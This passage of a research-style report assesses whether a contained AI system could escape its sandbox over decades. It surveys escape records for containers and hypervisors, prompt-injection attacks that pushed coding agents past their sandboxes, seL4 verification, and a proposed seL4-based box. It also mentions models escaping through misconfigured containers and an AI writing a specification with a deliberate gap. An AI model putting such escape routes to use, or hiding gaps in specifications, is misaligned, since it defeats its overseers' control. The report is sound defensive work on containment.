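Between those dates, the list of candidates grew by about 91 a day and the number of known fixes by about three. At that rate of fixing, clearing the existing list would take about 30 years, even if the models stopped searching. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports a lower count of fixes, with Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck finding only 217 in Anthropic's public ledger. The ledger covers about a fifth of the candidates and includes 1,654 duplicates.

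Many of the candidates in the backlog are minor, so it is less dangerous than it looks. Help Net Security reports figures from Echo, a software supply chain company, on 27 published flaws with official identifiers. Mythos had rated eight of them critical, but maintainers and independent scorers upheld only one of those ratings. Mythos usually erred by overlooking what an attacker would already need, such as a privileged password. Garrity adds that attackers are exploiting almost none of the flaws from the program. The review figures may also make the models look better than they are, since the outside experts probably didn't receive a random sample.

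Even so, people have to read every report to learn which ones matter. Anthropic calls this human review the rate-limiting step. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a trial in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects. By the summer, curl's maintainers were so tired that they refused all vulnerability reports during July.

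AI can write fixes for flaws as well as report them, but with mixed results. OpenSSL accepted AISLE's patches for five of the twelve January flaws. The title of Bressers (2026), *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet*, summarizes an interview with a co-author of a study on AI-written patches. Stenberg found that some of the fixes Anthropic's service suggested were almost exactly right, but most needed a person to write the final version, and one would have introduced the vulnerability it was supposed to remove.

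Installing patches quickly also has risks. In mid-November, outages hit Microsoft, Apple, JPMorgan Chase and the US aviation regulator within about a week, and Hendrix and Faler cite reporting that rushed patches may have caused them. An outage like that gives operators a reason to wait longer before installing the next patch.

Waiting to fix a flaw has become riskier. In RAND's data, the median time to develop an exploit for a zero-day was 22 days. Anthropic has since used a model to build a working exploit from a known Linux flaw in under a day, for less than $2,000. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarizes Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents undermine the custom of keeping a flaw secret until a fix is ready, because open-source developers work in public and agents can work out the flaw from the traces those developers leave.

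### Will attackers or defenders gain?

Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to gain the advantage eventually. When fuzzing tools first spread, people feared that they would mainly help attackers. Attackers did use them, but defenders now run them continuously on important software. Carlini and colleagues think language models will follow the same path, with developers using them to fix bugs before new code ships. They warn that attackers could have the advantage in the short term and that the transition may be "tumultuous".

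By late 2026, a few signs supported that forecast. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, thought the worst of the flood of patches might be over, according to Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds Wonders If Linux's AI-Prompted Patch Flood Has Peaked* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress* notes that AI-written fixes had begun to outnumber bug reports in one part of the kernel. But fewer patches could also mean that current tools have found all the flaws they can, and curl's history suggests that better tools will find more.

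Defenders need much more than a modest lead to maintain containment. Suppose updates add *a* usable flaws a year to a box, and the system inside has probability *p* of finding each one before the defenders remove it. In the long run, the hazard rate is about *a* × *p*, which must stay below 0.35% a year for containment to have a 90% chance of lasting 30 years. If updates add one usable flaw every ten years, the defenders have to remove more than 96% of them before the system finds them, which means removing flaws about 28 times as fast as the system finds them. If the two sides are equally fast, updates can add only one usable flaw about every 140 years.

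Operators of a box have several advantages over defenders of ordinary software. They can choose a small codebase and refuse most updates, which lowers *a*. They can search it for flaws with every available model before putting a new system inside, and they can shut the box down while they repair a flaw, whereas a bank or an airline has to keep running. They also need to fix only the flaws in their own barrier, not tens of thousands across all open-source software. These advantages shrink if the system inside is better at finding flaws than the models used to check the box, as is likely whenever a laboratory boxes its newest model for the first time.

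## Where do sandboxes and hypervisors fail, and how often?

Operators who can choose a small codebase for a box need to know which parts to leave out. The public record covers sandboxes and hypervisors better than any other layer, because cloud companies put customers who don't trust each other on the same machine and contests pay people to break the barriers between them. The record shows fairly clearly where these barriers fail, but how often they fail is much harder to work out, because the record depends on who was looking and how much a sponsor would pay them.

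### Settings, privileges and the shared kernel

Some escapes need no flaw in the software. Containers have options that expose the host's files or its other processes, because some legitimate programs, such as monitoring tools, need that access. If an operator leaves one of these options on for untrusted code, the code can use it to escape, and leading models already get out through common mistakes of this kind. Each new option also makes the setup harder to check, since twenty on/off settings allow more than a million combinations and nobody tests them all.

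Programs also tend to have more rights than their work requires, because finding the minimum takes effort and a program with too few rights stops working. The extra rights may do no harm until somebody finds a flaw, but then they make the flaw more damaging. For example, some versions of Linux, including Red Hat's, let every user use KVM, the hypervisor inside the Linux kernel. When a KVM flaw became public in July 2026, Linux Pro Magazine's *New Linux Flaw Lets Attackers Escape VMs* (2026) reported that attackers could use it to take full control of those machines without starting from inside a virtual machine.

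Containers share the host's kernel so that they can start quickly and run without a second operating system. But this also lets untrusted code make requests directly to that kernel, which is a very large program.

Pwn2Own, a contest in which the Zero Day Initiative pays researchers to break into current products using flaws unknown to the vendor, gives some evidence of how well that kernel resists attack. *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (Childs, 2026) lists six entries that aimed to go from an ordinary account to full control of Red Hat's Linux. Four succeeded, one of them partly with a known flaw, one failed, and one was withdrawn. These contestants didn't start inside a container, and a well-configured container blocks many of the kernel functions that such attacks need. Still, a kernel that was successfully attacked four times in three days is a weak basis for containment that has to last for decades.

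The container runtime, the software that sets up each container, is also a weak point. It needs high privileges on the host to build the barrier, and it has to process files and settings that may come from someone untrusted. Extensions add to the risk, including the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, which lets containers use the graphics processors that most AI models run on. Contestants successfully attacked the toolkit once at the 2025 contest. In 2026 Childs recorded one successful attack on it and one failed attack on the first day, and another success on the second. The rules let contestants design the container image, the package of files from which a container starts, so a contained system that can't choose its own image would have fewer ways to attack. Operators can also leave the toolkit off the separate machine that runs a model's commands, because that machine often doesn't need graphics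 processors even though the model does.

Coding agents did worst of all. Contestants made 11 attempts on Claude Code, OpenAI Codex and Cursor in 2026, and ten worked. In these tests, an outside attacker used something like a web page or a file to make the agent act beyond its sandbox and permissions. Five of the ten successful attempts used flaws that somebody had already found. That suggests these sandboxes, which correspond to the tool process in a layered box, still have many flaws that are easy to find.

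*An empirical analysis of vulnerabilities in virtualization technologies* found that hypervisors and containers share weaknesses, most of them in security features such as permissions and access control.

### What a hypervisor has to imitate

A virtual machine runs its own kernel, which expects a whole computer, so the hypervisor has to imitate one, including devices such as network cards, disks and screens. Perez-Botero, Szefer and Lee (2013), in *Characterizing Hypervisor Vulnerabilities in Cloud Computing Servers*, explain that a normal installation of QEMU, a widely used device simulator, can imitate several models of each device. Each model adds code that runs outside the virtual machine and has to handle whatever the virtual machine sends. This code works with complicated data, which gives attackers more to exploit. By contrast, the code that takes over when a virtual machine attempts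 a restricted operation handles simple values of fixed size, and flaws there rarely do more than crash a machine.

Memory is a harder problem because a guest is written to control the computer's memory, and real control would let it read or change memory that belongs to the host and to other guests. The hypervisor therefore keeps tables that translate the guest's memory addresses into real ones, and a mistake in those tables can expose the host's or another guest's data. Newer processors do much of this translation in hardware, but KVM still uses a software version for nested virtualization, where a guest runs guests of its own.

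Helper programs connect guests to networks, show their screens to people elsewhere, or let administrators manage them through a web page. A guest could run without most of these programs, but remote management software accounted for 9 of the 59 flaws in the 2013 survey of Xen, an open-source hypervisor. A 2016 flaw in the smart-card feature of a remote-display program for KVM, another open-source hypervisor, could crash a guest and possibly let an outsider run code.

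The table compares that survey with *A Methodology for Enabling Forensic Analysis Using Hypervisor Vulnerabilities Data* (Chandramouli, Singhal and colleagues, 2019), which sorts the flaws reported in 2016 and 2017 in nearly the same way.

| Component | Xen, to July 2012 (59 flaws) | KVM, to July 2012 (38) | Xen, 2016–17 (83) | KVM, 2016–17 (20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated devices and networking | 34% | 39% | 29% | 20% |
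| Memory management | 7% | 5% | 41% | 25% |
| Virtual processors | 10% | 29% | 7% | 20% |
| Interrupts and timers | 3% | 11% | 8% | 15% |
| Guest requests and restricted operations | 10% | 8% | 5% | 15% |
| Management software | 27% | 8% | 10% | 0% |
| Optional add-ons | 8% | 0% | 0% | 5% |

Devices were the largest source of flaws in the first survey, and memory management was the largest in the second. Neither survey shows whether the memory code got worse or more people began to examine it. The KVM figures for 2016–17 come from only 20 flaws, so one flaw more or less changes a share by about five percentage points.

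An attacker inside a guest, where a contained AI system would be, could trigger 80 of the 83 later flaws in Xen and 18 of the 20 in KVM. But most of these flaws wouldn't have let it escape. The most common effect was a crash or loss of service, and only eight Xen flaws and two KVM flaws, about one in ten for each hypervisor, could let an attacker run code of their choice. (Chandramouli and colleagues give 7% because they divide by the number of effects, and some flaws had several.) The true share of escapes may be higher, since another 33 Xen flaws could raise an attacker's privileges. When the researchers tried two Xen flaws in a laboratory, both gave a guest control of the privileged virtual machine that manages the others.

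These surveys are old, and they cover only open-source products. Perez-Botero and colleagues left out VMware because outsiders knew little about its internals. They left out Microsoft's Hyper-V partly because they found only three publicly reported flaws in it. That low number might mean that Hyper-V was unusually secure, or that few outsiders could study it.

### A dated record of escapes

More recent evidence comes from contests and individual disclosures. Here are the main public cases from 2025 and 2026, including one flaw that didn't lead to a working escape.

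| Date | Product | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| May 15, 2025 | Docker Desktop | Escape at Pwn2Own |
| May 16, 2025 | VMware ESXi | First ESXi escape in the contest's history |
| May 16 and 17, 2025 | Oracle VirtualBox | Two escapes; the second team also took over Windows |
| May 17, 2025 | VMware ESXi | Second escape, partly with a flaw from an earlier entry |
| May 17, 2025 | VMware Workstation | Escape at Pwn2Own |
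| May 17, 2025 | NVIDIA Container Toolkit | Escape at Pwn2Own |
| April 7, 2026 | Unnamed hypervisor in a memory-safe language | Anthropic announced a memory flaw that its AI had found; no working escape |
| May 14 and 15, 2026 | NVIDIA Container Toolkit | Two escapes and one failed attempt |
| May 16, 2026 | VMware ESXi | Escape through a simulated network card, reaching a second guest; another attempt failed |
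| June 2026 | KVM on Arm processors | A researcher published an escape |
| July 7, 2026 | KVM on Intel and AMD processors | Escape through a 16-year-old flaw in memory management |
| August 6, 2026 | KVM on Intel and AMD processors | Escape through a memory-management flaw, dangerous since 2020 |

ESXi, which companies run directly on their servers, is among the best-known commercial hypervisors. Childs (2025), in *Pwn2Own Berlin 2025*, credits the first successful attack on it to Nguyen Hoang Thach of the security company STAR Labs. A different researcher broke it again the next day. In 2026 Thach returned with a new attack, which Childs reports earned $200,000 because it ran code in a second guest as well as on the hypervisor. Three of the four attempts on ESXi over the two years succeeded, two of them by Thach.

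The Hacker News (2026) attributes all three KVM escapes to one security researcher, Hyunwoo Kim. Kim had become very good at finding flaws in one part of the software, and there was a large reward for finding them. The cluster of disclosures in the summer of 2026 therefore doesn't mean that KVM suddenly became less secure.

The July flaw had been in Linux for 16 years, according to SecurityWeek's *Linux Kernel Vulnerability Allows VM Escape on Intel and AMD Systems*. Red Hat (2026) traces the mistake behind the August flaw to 2008, but it became seriously dangerous only in 2020, when developers changed how KVM keeps track of memory. The old FFmpeg flaw also began as a mild error that later work made serious.

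Both flaws mattered mainly on machines that offered nested virtualization to untrusted guests. An attacker also needed administrator rights inside the guest. Cloud customers usually have those rights, and so would an AI agent with its own virtual machine. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Cybersecurity Announcement* (2026) said there was no known real-world use of the July flaw. Kim didn't claim any real-world use of the August flaw either, and said attackers would have to adapt the published demonstration before it worked in a commercial cloud.

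The public learns of most escapes only after a delay. Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Find 47 Zero-Days at Pwn2Own Berlin* (2026) explains that makers have 90 days to repair flaws from Pwn2Own before the organizers publish details. VMware (2026) released its fix for Thach's second attack on July 29, 74 days after the contest. Linux developers added a fix for the August KVM flaw sooner, ten days after Kim reported it. But when the flaw became public 16 days later, several supported releases of Debian, a widely used version of Linux, were still vulnerable. Operators of a box may have to choose between shutting it down for weeks and running it with a flaw that others know about.

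### Why unclaimed prizes are weak evidence

The largest prize for escaping a virtual machine at Pwn2Own was $250,000, for Hyper-V. The organizers offered it in Zero Day Initiative's *Announcing Pwn2Own Berlin and Introducing an AI Category* and again in 2026. Nobody won it in either year because nobody tried for it on stage. Childs (2025), in *Pwn2Own Berlin*, lists no Hyper-V entry, and neither does the 2026 schedule. The unclaimed prize therefore doesn't show that Hyper-V resisted the world's best attackers.

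Four other targets had no entries in 2026: KVM (a $50,000 prize), Amazon's Firecracker ($100,000), and the container systems containerd and Docker Engine ($60,000 each). The lack of entries doesn't show that these targets were secure. KVM had a 16-year-old flaw during the contest, which Linux developers fixed just over a month later, on June 19, after Kim had demonstrated it to Google. Ars Technica's *Google pays $250K for Linux vulnerability allowing guest VM escapes* (2026) reported his reward, which was five times what Pwn2Own had offered for a KVM escape. Kim had competed at the contest, but he attacked Red Hat's Linux, for which he won $5,000. He may or may not have had the KVM attack by then.

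Some researchers may also have wanted to enter but couldn't. Hackread's *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026 Closes With $1.3 Million in Zero-Day Payouts* (2026) reports that the contest ran out of slots for the first time in its 19-year history.

Prizes reflect how hard sponsors think a target is to break, but also how much they care about it. Changing a prize does not make the software easier or harder to break. Vela (2021), in *Trick & Treat! Paying Leets and Sweets for Linux Kernel privescs*, announced that Google would pay $31,337 or $50,337 for attacks on the Linux kernel, depending mainly on whether the flaw was already known. Google's later program for KVM escapes, kvmCTF, pays up to $250,000. Childs (2026), in *Announcing Pwn2Own Berlin for 2026*, explains that the Firecracker prize rose because Amazon helped pay for the contest.

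The tests are narrow. Google (2024) describes kvmCTF as a setup with one host and one guest, which researchers reserve time to attack. It rewards them only for previously unknown flaws (zero-days), but a real containment system could also fail because its operators hadn't installed a known fix. Pwn2Own excludes some optional components, such as 3D graphics acceleration and certain older network adapters, so its results don't cover every feature a company might switch on. Contestants get three attempts of ten minutes each, so a failure can mean that the attack was unreliable. A contained AI system might be able to retry for months.

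People enter hacking contests only when they think they have an attack that works, so contest results don't measure how often a hypervisor will fail. ESXi's three losses in four attempts, for example, don't mean that it has a 75% chance of failing each year. To estimate a rate, we would need to know the total time spent searching for attacks, including by people who found none. If ten teams each searched for six months and two succeeded, the rate would be 0.4 escapes per team-year. If a hundred teams had each searched that long and only two had succeeded, it would be 0.04. Contest reports don't include the total search time, and a laboratory running thousands of AI agents could do far more searching in a year than all the contestants combined.

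A successful escape proves that the version under attack had at least one usable flaw. How long the flaw existed can be more informative than the contest result. KVM machines that offered nested virtualization to their guests had a usable flaw for 16 years, including long periods when the public knew of no such escape. In the Poisson model from earlier, a box on such a machine had no chance of being free of flaws, so it could hold only as long as nobody inside found the flaw. A system with a 1% chance of finding it each year would have had a 15% chance over the 16 years, and one with a 10% chance each year would have had an 81% chance.

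### Do smaller hypervisors hold better?

If features bring flaws, an obvious remedy is to build a hypervisor with very few features. Perez-Botero and colleagues recommended a small set of secure device drivers in place of many overlapping ones. Firecracker, which Amazon Web Services (AWS) built to run many customers' short jobs on shared machines, follows this approach. It gives each guest only a few simple devices and leaves out the screens, sound cards and other hardware that a general-purpose simulator can imitate.

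The surveys give a rough idea of how much a minimal design might help. If it removed every KVM flaw in devices, management software and add-ons, it would have prevented 18 of the 38 flaws in the first survey but only 5 of the 20 in the second. If the hazard rate fell in the same proportion, a box with a 1% chance of failing each year would improve to between 0.53% and 0.75%, still well above the 0.35% target. The real benefit could be larger, because device flaws may be more useful to attackers than the average flaw, and because a minimal design can also drop risky features of memory management, such as nested virtualization. But Firecracker runs on KVM, so it can't remove flaws in the parts of KVM that it needs.

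Memory-safe programming languages can also help, because they prevent many memory-handling mistakes. Firecracker's developers used one, Rust. But the flaw that Anthropic's Mythos Preview found in April 2026 was in a hypervisor written in a memory-safe language. Carlini and colleagues explain that such a program must switch off the language's protection to work with raw memory when it deals with hardware. The flaw was in code that did this. It let a guest write to the host's memory outside the permitted area, which made it easy to crash the host. The model couldn't use the flaw to take control of the host, although Carlini and colleagues thought it might be useful as part of a larger attack.

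They didn't name the hypervisor, because its makers hadn't yet fixed it. On the same day, AWS's *CVE-2026-5747* (2026) announced a fix for a memory flaw in Firecracker that Anthropic had reported. Neither publication connects the two, so they may be different flaws. The Firecracker flaw could let a guest with administrator rights crash the program that ran it and, under further conditions, possibly run code on the host. AWS said none of its own services were affected.

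A more radical design, NoHype, removes the hypervisor and runs virtual machines directly on the hardware. Perez-Botero and colleagues say it can still start and stop them and run several at once. This leaves no hypervisor to attack, but isolation then depends more heavily on the processor, which has its own flaws.

Minimal hypervisors also tend to gain features over time. The Firecracker flaw was in an optional way of connecting devices and affected only versions from 1.13.0 onward. The option was off by default, and operators who left it off were not exposed to the flaw, but AWS warned that turning it off could slow a guest's data transfers. Operators who want a hypervisor to stay minimal will have to keep refusing features that improve performance.

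## How long have formally verified systems held?

Leaving features out of a hypervisor reduces the number of flaws, but it doesn't show that none are left. Formal verification can show this for the code it covers, using a machine-checked mathematical proof that a program meets a written specification under stated assumptions. In the Poisson model, a proof that covered every way out of a box would reduce the average number of usable flaws, *m*, to zero, and the attacker's skill would no longer matter. No existing proof covers that much, but researchers have verified some of the code that matters most to a barrier, and that code has a far better record than ESXi or KVM.

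The seL4 microkernel, which Australian researchers developed from 2004 to 2009, has the longest record. A microkernel does only the jobs that need full control of the processor, such as dividing up memory and passing messages, and leaves file systems, networking and device drivers to ordinary programs. This keeps seL4 to about 10,000 lines of code, compared with more than 41 million in Linux. The team finished the first proof on July 29, 2009.

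### What the seL4 proofs establish

The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* describes several proofs that build on one another. They start from a specification, a mathematical description of how the kernel should respond to each request. The largest proof, of functional correctness, shows that the kernel's C code does what the specification describes and nothing more, whatever requests programs make. This rules out many common mistakes, such as writing past the end of a buffer.

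A compiler then translates the C code into a binary, the instructions that the processor runs, and compilers have bugs too. GCC, the compiler the team uses, is hundreds of thousands of lines long (Heiser 2026, *seL4*). For some processors, a separate set of tools proves that the binary behaves as the C code does, so nobody has to trust the compiler.

A kernel that matches its specification can still be insecure if the specification allows insecure behavior. The security proofs therefore show that, under the specification, a program can't change another program's data without permission (integrity), interfere with its access to resources (availability), or learn its secrets (confidentiality). Because the code does nothing outside the specification, these results also apply to the code. Permissions take the form of capabilities, tokens that give a program particular rights to one object, such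 as a page of memory or a message channel. A program that holds a capability for only one channel can't communicate through any other.

All of this depends on how people set the system up. If they give two programs write access to each other's memory, the kernel will allow the writes. Confidentiality holds only between groups of programs that the kernel schedules separately. Some versions also have a proof about the program that hands out permissions at start-up.

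### Which versions have the proofs?

seL4 runs on many processors with many optional features, and the proofs cover only some combinations. Andronick, in *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?*, warns that someone who downloads seL4 doesn't necessarily have a verified kernel. The table combines the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* with two announcements that it doesn't reflect. RISC-V International (2021) reported the binary proof for RISC-V, an open processor design, and Proofcraft (2026), a company that the leaders of the verification founded, reported the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm. A dash means that none of these sources lists a finished proof.

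| Version | C code | Binary | Integrity and confidentiality | Can host virtual machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| 32-bit Arm, hypervisor mode | Yes | – | – | Yes |
| 64-bit Arm, hypervisor mode | Yes | – | Yes, since August 2026 | Yes |
| 64-bit RISC-V | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| 64-bit x86 | Yes | – | – | No |

The seL4 proofs apply only when the kernel runs on a single processor core. Most data centers use x86 servers with many cores, so an operator who used seL4 to host virtual machines on one of these servers would be running an unverified version.

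Even the verified versions contain code that the proofs assume is correct. The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists about 340 lines of assembly code, which controls the processor directly, and about 1,200 lines that run only while the machine starts. The proofs also assume that the hardware works as its makers describe, and that devices with direct access to memory are absent or behave correctly. The part of the argument about the kernel's own use of memory depends on people having listed all the necessary conditions. The confidentiality proof doesn't cover leaks through timing.

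### The record since 2009

The seL4 Foundation, which maintains the seL4 kernel, reports no functional-correctness defects in the verified code since 2009, and no integrity defects since the integrity proofs were completed. Heiser's rule of thumb is one to three bugs per thousand lines, so 10,000 lines of ordinary code would contain 10 to 30 bugs.

Code not covered by the proofs has done less well. The seL4 Foundation has found small defects in every class of unverified code inside verified versions. It has found larger ones in versions without proofs, including those that support multiple cores and those that run virtual machines on x86. The table lists the security fixes from three releases, taken from the foundation's *Revision History for seL4*, *seL4 Version 14.0.0 Release* (2025) and *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026).

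| Fixed | Versions affected | Where the flaw was | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | 12.0.0 and 12.1.0 | Virtual machines on several Arm cores | Crash |
| July 2024 | All since 5.0.0 | 64-bit Arm without hypervisor mode | Crash |
| July 2024 | All since 4.0.0 | Cache handling on Arm | Old data stayed readable in cleared memory |
| November 2025 | 4.0.0 to 13.0.0 | Virtual machines on x86 | Crash |
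| July 2026 | 13.0.0 to 15.0.0 | Virtual machines on x86 | Escape, with control of the kernel |
| July 2026 | All earlier versions | Cache handling on 32-bit Arm | Crash |
| July 2026 | All earlier on 32-bit Arm; since 9.0.0 on 64-bit | Switching between programs on Arm | One guest could alter a value belonging to another |

Only one of these seven flaws let code take over the kernel. It was in support for 64-bit guests on x86, which the foundation added in July 2024, and it stayed there for two years. A guest could use it only with help from its monitor, the program outside the guest that imitates a computer for it.

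The last two flaws were in code that the proofs assume to be correct, so they also affected verified versions. Even if an operator had chosen a verified version and followed all the instructions, a program with the right permissions could have crashed the kernel, though not taken it over.

Work on the proofs also uncovers defects. Two people proving integrity for 64-bit Arm independently found a flaw in how the kernel handled virtual machines' timers, and several fixes in the July 2026 release came out of proof work.

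The versions a box would need have a shorter record. The 2009 proof was for a 32-bit Arm processor that the foundation stopped supporting in 2024 because it was old and unused. Proofcraft finished the functional-correctness proof for 64-bit Arm in April 2024, the integrity proof a year later, and the confidentiality proof in August 2026. A box that has to last thirty years will probably outlast its processors, and each replacement will need new proofs.

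### Did someone find a memory flaw despite the proof?

In a March 2025 Hacker News discussion titled *The SeL4 Microkernel*, a commenter disputed this record, saying that someone had found a memory corruption flaw in seL4 a few years earlier despite the proof. The commenter linked to the public fixes.

Because of the flaw, the kernel could overwrite part of its own reply when a program requested certain information, such as the physical address of a page of memory. In *aspec*, the note that accompanied the fix to the specification, Klein (2021) wrote that the old version "correctly modeled the currently wrong behaviour in C". The verified code and the specification therefore contained the same error, and the proof had correctly shown that they agreed.

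Some commenters thought this hardly counted as a failure of the proof. The commenter who raised it compared the kernel to a bridge that collapses despite being built exactly to specification. The foundation's claim of no functional-correctness defects still holds, because functional correctness means agreement with the specification, but the claim covers less than many readers would assume.

This flaw would have been of little use to an attacker. The kernel overwrote only the reply to the program that had made the request, so no program gained access to another's data. The foundation listed the fix under "Other Changes" in its 2024 release, not under the security fixes. A similar mistake in the rules for which programs can use which memory would be far more serious, and the integrity and confidentiality proofs are designed to catch such mistakes.

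### How hard have people tried to break seL4?

DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested seL4 in HACMS, a program to build vehicles that resist hacking. *seL4 in Australia* describes how the project rebuilt the software of real, easily hacked vehicles so that it resisted professional attackers. In a 2015 trial, attackers had six weeks with an unmanned helicopter and began with access to part of its computer system, but failed to take control, Quanta Magazine reported in 2016. This is close to what containment requires, since the attackers were already inside. In 2021 DARPA invited visitors to the DEF CON hacking conference to "steal" a drone, and Heiser reports that nobody compromised its seL4-based system.

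These tests were short, and the attackers were human. There is also little money in attacking seL4. The seL4 Foundation says it can't currently offer bug bounties, whereas Google paid $250,000 for a single KVM escape. seL4 runs in some electric cars made by the Chinese company NIO and in national security systems, but a breach of a national security system might never become public.

AI companies began to report flaws in 2026. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News* thanks Anthropic for reporting some of the issues fixed in version 17.0.0, which followed an audit of code the proofs don't cover. The foundation said all of the problems lay outside the proofs. Linux did much worse in a similar search. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* describes a single run that confirmed 948 flaws that could give an ordinary user greater control of a machine. The run cost $1.2 million, or about $1,300 per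 flaw.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to Linux, which does far more than seL4. A complete system built on seL4 also needs drivers, networking and storage, and flaws in these components can matter even if the kernel isolates the components from each other.

### Where other verified programs failed

Tests of other verified software also found bugs mostly in parts the proofs didn't cover. CompCert is a C compiler with a proof that its output behaves as the original program does. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, a 2011 study, tested whether compilers translated randomly generated programs correctly. After about six years of processor time, the researchers had found no translation errors in the version of CompCert they were testing, though they found errors in every other compiler they tried. They had earlier found bugs in a part of CompCert that the proof didn't cover.

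Fonseca and colleagues (2017) studied three verified distributed systems, in which several computers cooperate over a network. They found 16 bugs, some of which could crash servers or return wrong results. Most were where verified code met unverified code, and others were in the specifications or the verification tools. None was in the verified protocols that coordinated the computers.

The most recent test was of lean-zip, a program that compresses and unpacks files. Ten AI agents wrote it and proved its central functions correct in Lean, a programming language that also checks proofs. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes how its author gave the code to Anthropic's Claude in April 2026, with the proofs and documentation removed so that Claude wouldn't know anyone had verified it. Claude ran the program more than 105 million times on test inputs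 over about 19 hours.

Claude found two bugs. One was in lean-zip's code for reading archive files, about which nobody had proved anything, and it let a malicious file crash the program. The other was a memory flaw in every version of the Lean runtime up to then, the supporting software that every compiled Lean program needs. Claude found no memory flaws in the verified code.

That result is partly due to Lean itself, which prevents many memory mistakes even in programs that haven't been proved correct. One of lean-zip's main theorems establishes only that compressing data and then unpacking it returns the original. It doesn't cover files that no compressor produced, and an attacker can send one. Anyone verifying a barrier therefore has to prove how it handles hostile input.

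### An AI box built on seL4

Suppose a laboratory wants to contain a coding agent. The model runs elsewhere, and a 64-bit Arm computer runs its commands inside a Linux virtual machine, on one core. seL4 separates that virtual machine from everything else. Traffic can leave only through a small filter program, which passes approved traffic to a network card. The table shows how much of this setup today's proofs cover.

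| Part | Job | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Linux guest and agent's tools | Run the untrusted code | No proof, and none needed |
| Virtual machine monitor | Imitates a computer for the guest | No proof; seL4 should confine any damage |
| seL4's C code | Keeps the parts separate | Proved |
| seL4's binary | The version that actually runs | No proof listed for this processor; depends on the compiler |
| Assembly, cache handling and start-up code | Control the hardware directly | Assumed correct |
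| Initial permissions | Decide which parts can communicate | Proof in progress for this processor |
| Network driver and the program that shares the card | Send and receive traffic | No proof |
| IOMMU | Hardware that limits which memory the card can use | Outside the proofs |
| Filter | Decides what leaves the box | No proof unless the laboratory writes one |
| Processor and memory | Run everything | Assumed to work |

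The main advantage of this design, shown in the first two rows, is that the box doesn't depend on any of Linux's code, so an AI system that takes over the whole guest gains nothing outside it. According to Heiser, the monitor is also outside the trusted computing base, because each virtual machine has its own monitor.

The box depends on only a small amount of unproved software. LionsOS, an operating system built on seL4, has a network driver of 569 lines, compared with 4,775 for the Linux driver for the same hardware, and the programs that share devices among its components each have fewer than 500. If the filter also takes 500 lines, the total is roughly 3,100, including the assembly and start-up code. At one to three bugs per thousand lines, this code would contain about three to nine bugs. If one in ten could be used for an escape, which is roughly the share of hypervisor flaws that clearly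 let an attacker run code, *m* is between 0.3 and 0.9. The chance that this software has no usable flaw is then 40% to 73%.

If the laboratory also proved the driver, the sharing program and the filter, only the assembly and start-up code would remain unproved, and the chance would rise to between 63% and 86%. That is still below 90%, even before counting flaws in the hardware or the compiler. These figures are rough. The remaining code probably contains fewer usable flaws than the rule of thumb implies, because experts have reviewed it with unusual care and the start-up code finishes before the agent begins work. Even so, the calculation shows why a few thousand unproved lines can matter more than ten thousand proved ones.

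The box would also be slow and awkward to use. A single processor core isn't much for a coding agent. The model itself couldn't run inside the box, because the graphics processors it runs on have direct access to memory and need large, unverified drivers. Heiser says that most successful seL4 projects involved either seL4's creators or several graduates of the university where they work.

### Can AI make proofs cheap enough?

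Verified software has stayed small because proofs take so much work. The first seL4 proof took 11 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,500 lines of C, not counting tools that the team could reuse. Heiser says the effort grows with the square of the specification's size, so a kernel with a specification ten times as large might take 1,100 person-years. Proofs also fall behind the code. *seL4 in Australia* gave early 2020 as the expected completion date for verifying a new way of sharing processor time. Proofcraft finished the functional-correctness proof in June 2026, for RISC-V only.

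AI is quickly lowering the cost of formal verification. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, in work with the company Theorem. The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*), 900 times the length of the first seL4 proof. Claude worked on the compiled code, so the results don't depend on a compiler being correct, and it found bugs that people had missed for years. Security properties are usually narrower than functional correctness, so these libraries don't have the same assurance as seL4. Still, verification on this scale wasn't feasible when every proof needed a specialist.

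Proofs that took little work to produce would help most with maintaining a box that has to last decades. Operators could require a new proof before installing any update, which would stop updates from adding the kinds of flaws the proof rules out. They could also verify the drivers and filters that make up much of the unproved software in the example. Heiser expects a separate project to finish verifying LionsOS in 2027, and work on multicore versions of seL4 is under way.

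Cloud companies have begun to use proofs for the same kind of barrier that a box needs. AWS announced its Nitro Isolation Engine with its Graviton5 processor in December 2025. This small component separates customers' virtual machines, and AWS says it has formally verified the isolation. Neutrality is building a hypervisor called Atoll on top of seL4, with a proof that customers' workloads stay separate. Neutrality also found the x86 flaw that the foundation fixed in November 2025. Both products are too new to show much about how such barriers hold up over decades, but if many customers adopt them, attackers will have far more reason to attack them than they ever had to attack seL4.

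Making proofs easier to produce doesn't make their assumptions true, and people still have to decide what to prove. A small checking program can verify every step in 180 million lines of proof, but somebody has to read the specification and judge whether it forbids everything it should. If a laboratory lets an AI write the specification as well as the code and the proof, a mistake or a deliberate gap in the specification would pass every automatic check. The mistaken reply in seL4 got through this way, even though experts wrote its specification and had no reason to hide anything.

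## What does the gap between specification and hardware cost?

Containment could fail even if the kernel's specification forbids everything it should, because proofs about software assume an idealised machine. Heiser explains that the proofs about seL4's binary start from a formal model of the instruction set, the list of operations that a processor offers to programs. The model describes each instruction's effect on memory and on the processor's own storage, but not how long the instruction takes or what else happens inside the chip. The table shows where real machines differ from the model.

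| In the model | In a real machine | Risk |
|---|---|---|
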